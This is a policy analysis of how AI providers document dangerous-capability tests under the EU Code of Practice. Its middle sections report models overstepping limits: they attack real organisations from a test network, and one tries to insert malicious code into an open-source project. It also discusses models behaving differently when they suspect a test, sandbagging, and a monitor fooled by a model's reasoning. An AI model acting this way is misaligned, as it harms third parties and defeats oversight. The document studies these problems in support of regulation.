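Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The mean was 41, down 17 points from 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Part of the fall came from stricter scoring on several indicators. Companies were also less willing to take part, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, against 74% a year earlier. The index covers much more than testing, including training data and energy use, so IBM's lead does not show that it tests for dangerous capabilities better than other companies. The lowest scores are more informative. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or how they reduce them.

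The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to the subject of Section 2. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded them. Six indicators concern risk assessment, including elicitation, human uplift trials and independent review of the company's tests. No company earned more than a C+ in that area. The experts found that almost none had a truly independent review, and they criticised the leading companies for not discussing how they choose which risks to test. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal use of the model, and it finished that testing only after a period of broad internal use.

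The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. Its findings also go out of date quickly. It reported that no company had run uplift trials on the flagship models it assessed, but Anthropic described such trials in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later in June.

EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index grades the models themselves. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, describe how they ran 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks on 18 models, sorted by the Code's four specified risks. They left answers to the original questions out of the scores, because models may have seen those questions in training. Instead they scored answers to reworded versions and to simulated work situations built around the same harmful request. Both indices cover the same nine companies:

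| Company | Future of Life Institute, risk assessment grade | EuroSafeAI, safety score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 73.5 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 67.5 |
| Google | C+ | 50.9 |
| Meta | D+ | 33.9 |
| xAI | D- | 59.6 |
| Z.ai | F | 59.3 |
| Alibaba | F | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek | F | 31.6 |
| Mistral | F | 17.9 |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on both risk assessment and model behaviour, but xAI and Z.ai score higher than Google on model behaviour despite far lower risk assessment grades. A company can publish very little about its tests and still have a model that refuses many harmful requests. Thin documentation therefore means that the provider has given officials little reason to think the model safe, but it does not show that the model is dangerous.

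The EuroSafeAI scores also depend on how the researchers combine the answers. When they count only a model's worst answer to each question, scores fall by 14 to 37 points. Much of that could be chance. If a model answers safely 90% of the time and each question has five variants, all five answers are safe only 59% of the time, a fall of 31 points even though no variant is harder for the model than the others. Some variants may also have tested something else, since a human check found that only 83% of a sample kept the original harm. A provider that averages over several versions of a question should say so, because an attacker needs only one version that works.

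All of this is indirect evidence about Section 2 documentation. The confidential file could be much fuller than the public report, since the law requires detail and the provider has less reason to withhold trade secrets or hazardous content. It could also contain more mistakes, because rivals, journalists and academics will never read it and correct them. Mistral's F is based on what it had made public, and the AI Office may hold more. Even a high score for reporting would be weak evidence of good testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that combines published test results from many sources, warns that its completeness scores measure how adequate the reporting is, not how thorough the evaluation was.

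### A test environment that was not as described

Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity tests show how a provider can describe a test in good faith and still get it wrong. In these tests, a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the environment, built by an outside partner, Irregular, had a live connection. Neither company knew this until late July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

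If Anthropic had documented these tests in June, it could have written that the model attempted the challenges in a simulated network without internet access and without cyber safeguards. That description covers the environment, access and safeguards, as a good reporting standard would require, and an official would have had no reason to question it. The error about internet access also affects what the scores mean, because a model with access can look up techniques or spend its time attacking the wrong target.

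Random samples would almost certainly not have exposed the problem. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found incidents in six of them. An official who received 500 random samples from those runs would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of the six.

Anthropic found the incidents because it had kept the transcripts, but its search was incomplete. In August, while gathering files for an investigation by METR, it noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A provider's assurance that it has checked its logs is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

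Anthropic also had to change its explanation. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had repeatedly reasoned that the systems around them were part of the simulation. In its September assessment, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said.

Anthropic's researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual pieces of that evidence to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task.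 An automated monitor that read this reasoning was also persuaded that the setting was simulated, and would have missed the incident.

Anthropic had no warning of misconduct this severe from its audits before release. It had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits, but it has since added one. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, gives differences between test settings and the real world as one reason evaluations fail to predict performance. In this case the setting was more real than its designers believed, whereas the usual worry is that a test is too artificial.

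Under the Code, a signatory that discovers such an error has to consider updating its Model Report, since Measure 7.6 covers developments that materially undermine an evaluation's external validity. To prevent the error, the provider would have to check the environment before testing. A useful entry would state how and when the team confirmed that the network was closed and whether anyone monitored the traffic during the runs, because "No internet access" on its own only repeats the instructions to the model.

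### Models that say they are being tested

UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access deliberately switched on and filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of the runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 such actions, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the most serious case, in which a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The developer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

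Unlike Anthropic, UK AISI knew what its test environment was connected to. But what models do in such a test is hard to interpret. Suppose a provider ran the same kind of challenge on an older and a newer model, and the newer one attacked less often but said more often that it was being tested. The newer model might be better behaved, or it might behave better only when it thinks it is being tested.

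The following invented figures show what a provider could leave out.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model said it was being tested | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Attacks in all runs | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Attacks in runs without such a remark | 36 of 90 (40%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The provider could truthfully report that attacks had fallen by three quarters. But in the runs where the model did not mention a test, the rate fell only from 40% to 30%, and with just 30 runs of the newer model, that difference could easily be due to chance. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how the newer model acts when it takes the situation to be real, though it may still be safer. The last row is only a rough guide, because models do not always write down what they notice.

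A model that suspects a test may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the setting was simulated, which it was. An official who knows only that a model suspected a test therefore cannot tell whether the result overstates or understates the risk. The provider should report how often the model said it suspected a test, and how it behaved when it did and did not say so.

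A model can also score lower on a capability test because it recognises the test. Under the European Commission's Code, a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, is engaging in deception. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to minimise this risk, and the Code lists the ability to detect an evaluation among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. But the required contents of the Model Report don't include whether the model noticed the test. A signatory would have to cover this under elicitation, or under the transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

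Better tools or prompts bring out the ability missed in ordinary under-elicitation, but a sandbagging model can hold back even when it has them. A provider can look for sandbagging by removing clues that reveal the test, checking for unexplained drops in performance between versions, or training the model further on similar tasks. It can also examine the model's internal activity, though this gave Anthropic only weak evidence about whether Mythos 5 believed its own statements. The Anthropic and UK AISI incidents are not evidence of sandbagging, since both concerned what models were willing to do rather than how well they could do it.

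### The choices behind the findings

Even a complete and correct account of the tests leaves out why the provider settled on those tests and on that reading of the results. This is the core of the argument that Martino Lena made in November 2026. In her view the AI Office receives findings and methods, while the judgements that shaped them look like technical details. She gives three examples:

- **Scoring refusals.** OpenAI counted a refusal by GPT-6 Astra as a success in its capability tests, on the ground that a model that declines may well be able to do the task.
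- **Releasing with weaker monitoring.** OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, treating the model's own alignment as the main safeguard.
- **Choosing who tests.** Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later its chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators.

She accepts that each decision may be defensible. Her complaint is that nobody can contest a choice that does not appear as one.

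The way a provider scores refusals can change the result considerably. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, fails 45 and refuses 25. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures, 40% if they are left out, and 55% if they count as successes. OpenAI counts them as successes, which risks overstating the danger, while counting them as failures risks understating it.

However, the Code requires signatories to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and to justify certain choices of method. How well this answers her depends on the example. It mostly answers her on refusals, because the Model Report must describe how the provider scored each test, so an official would see the scoring rule and could ask the reason for it.

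It goes further on monitoring, because the Model Report must justify the decision to release the model, and Measure 7.5 covers a loss of readable reasoning. Martino Lena is right that better experiments can't settle how much loss of monitoring is acceptable, but a signatory has to put its answer in writing, and the AI Office can dispute it.

The Code does little about the choice of evaluators. A signatory must explain why it picked its evaluators, but not why it turned others away. It might record a refusal as a "key decision", but the Code does not define that term. Companies that have not signed the Code do not have to explain their choice, and the Annex does not require reasons for decisions.

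Martino Lena proposes that the next version of the Code include a taxonomy of the points in a model's life where such judgements are unavoidable. Providers would state what they chose at each point and on what principle, and the AI Office could see which companies stand out. The main advantage over Measure 10.1 is that providers could no longer decide which decisions were important enough to record. If they had to fill in the taxonomy as they went along, they also could not wait for a request before compiling their reasons.

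Providers could answer every point on a list with the same stock paragraph, and a new kind of choice would go unrecorded until someone added it to the list. The AI Office could find out how serious these problems are without waiting for a new Code. In its next requests for information, it could ask every provider of a systemic-risk model how they score refusals, who decided to stop testing, and which evaluators they turned down.

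### Is it only paperwork?

A sceptic could conclude from the evidence so far that the documentation is only paperwork. Providers describe their own tests, and a complete description doesn't make a test good. A provider can also be sincere but wrong, or write a dishonest account that is indistinguishable from an honest one. A regulator with few staff may also start to treat complete files as a sign of good testing.

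The best reply is that the AI Office can hold a provider to a written statement. Evidence from logs, an external evaluator or a former employee may later contradict the statement, and the Commission can then ask why. Without it, the provider could describe its tests after an accident in whatever way suited it. Anthropic's reversal is a small example. Its July explanation was specific enough for the company's researchers to check against the transcripts, and they found that the transcripts did not support it.

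The Commission can fine a provider for misleading information, but this threat works only for statements precise enough to be false. "The test network had no internet connection" can turn out to be untrue, while "we ran the tests in a suitably secure environment" hardly can, so careful lawyers will prefer the second sentence. The AI Office can counter this by treating vague descriptions as incomplete, which the word "detailed" in Annex XI allows. It can also formally request that the provider confirm the precise version, since the risk of a fine is clearest for replies to formal requests.

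The Commission can fine a provider for a false statement only if it also shows intent or negligence. A provider that sincerely believed its network was closed would have a defence, and the dispute would depend on what it had done to check. After the July incidents, Anthropic listed measures that would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, including validating every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time. With this list public, another provider would find it harder to argue that it could not have known its network was open.

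The reply depends on evidence coming to light that contradicts the documentation. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the false description of Anthropic's test environment might still be uncorrected. The Code also sets no retention period for raw transcripts, although signatories must keep the Section 2 descriptions for ten years. If a provider deletes its transcripts a year after release, an official in 2030 will still have its statement about the test environment but may have nothing to check it against.
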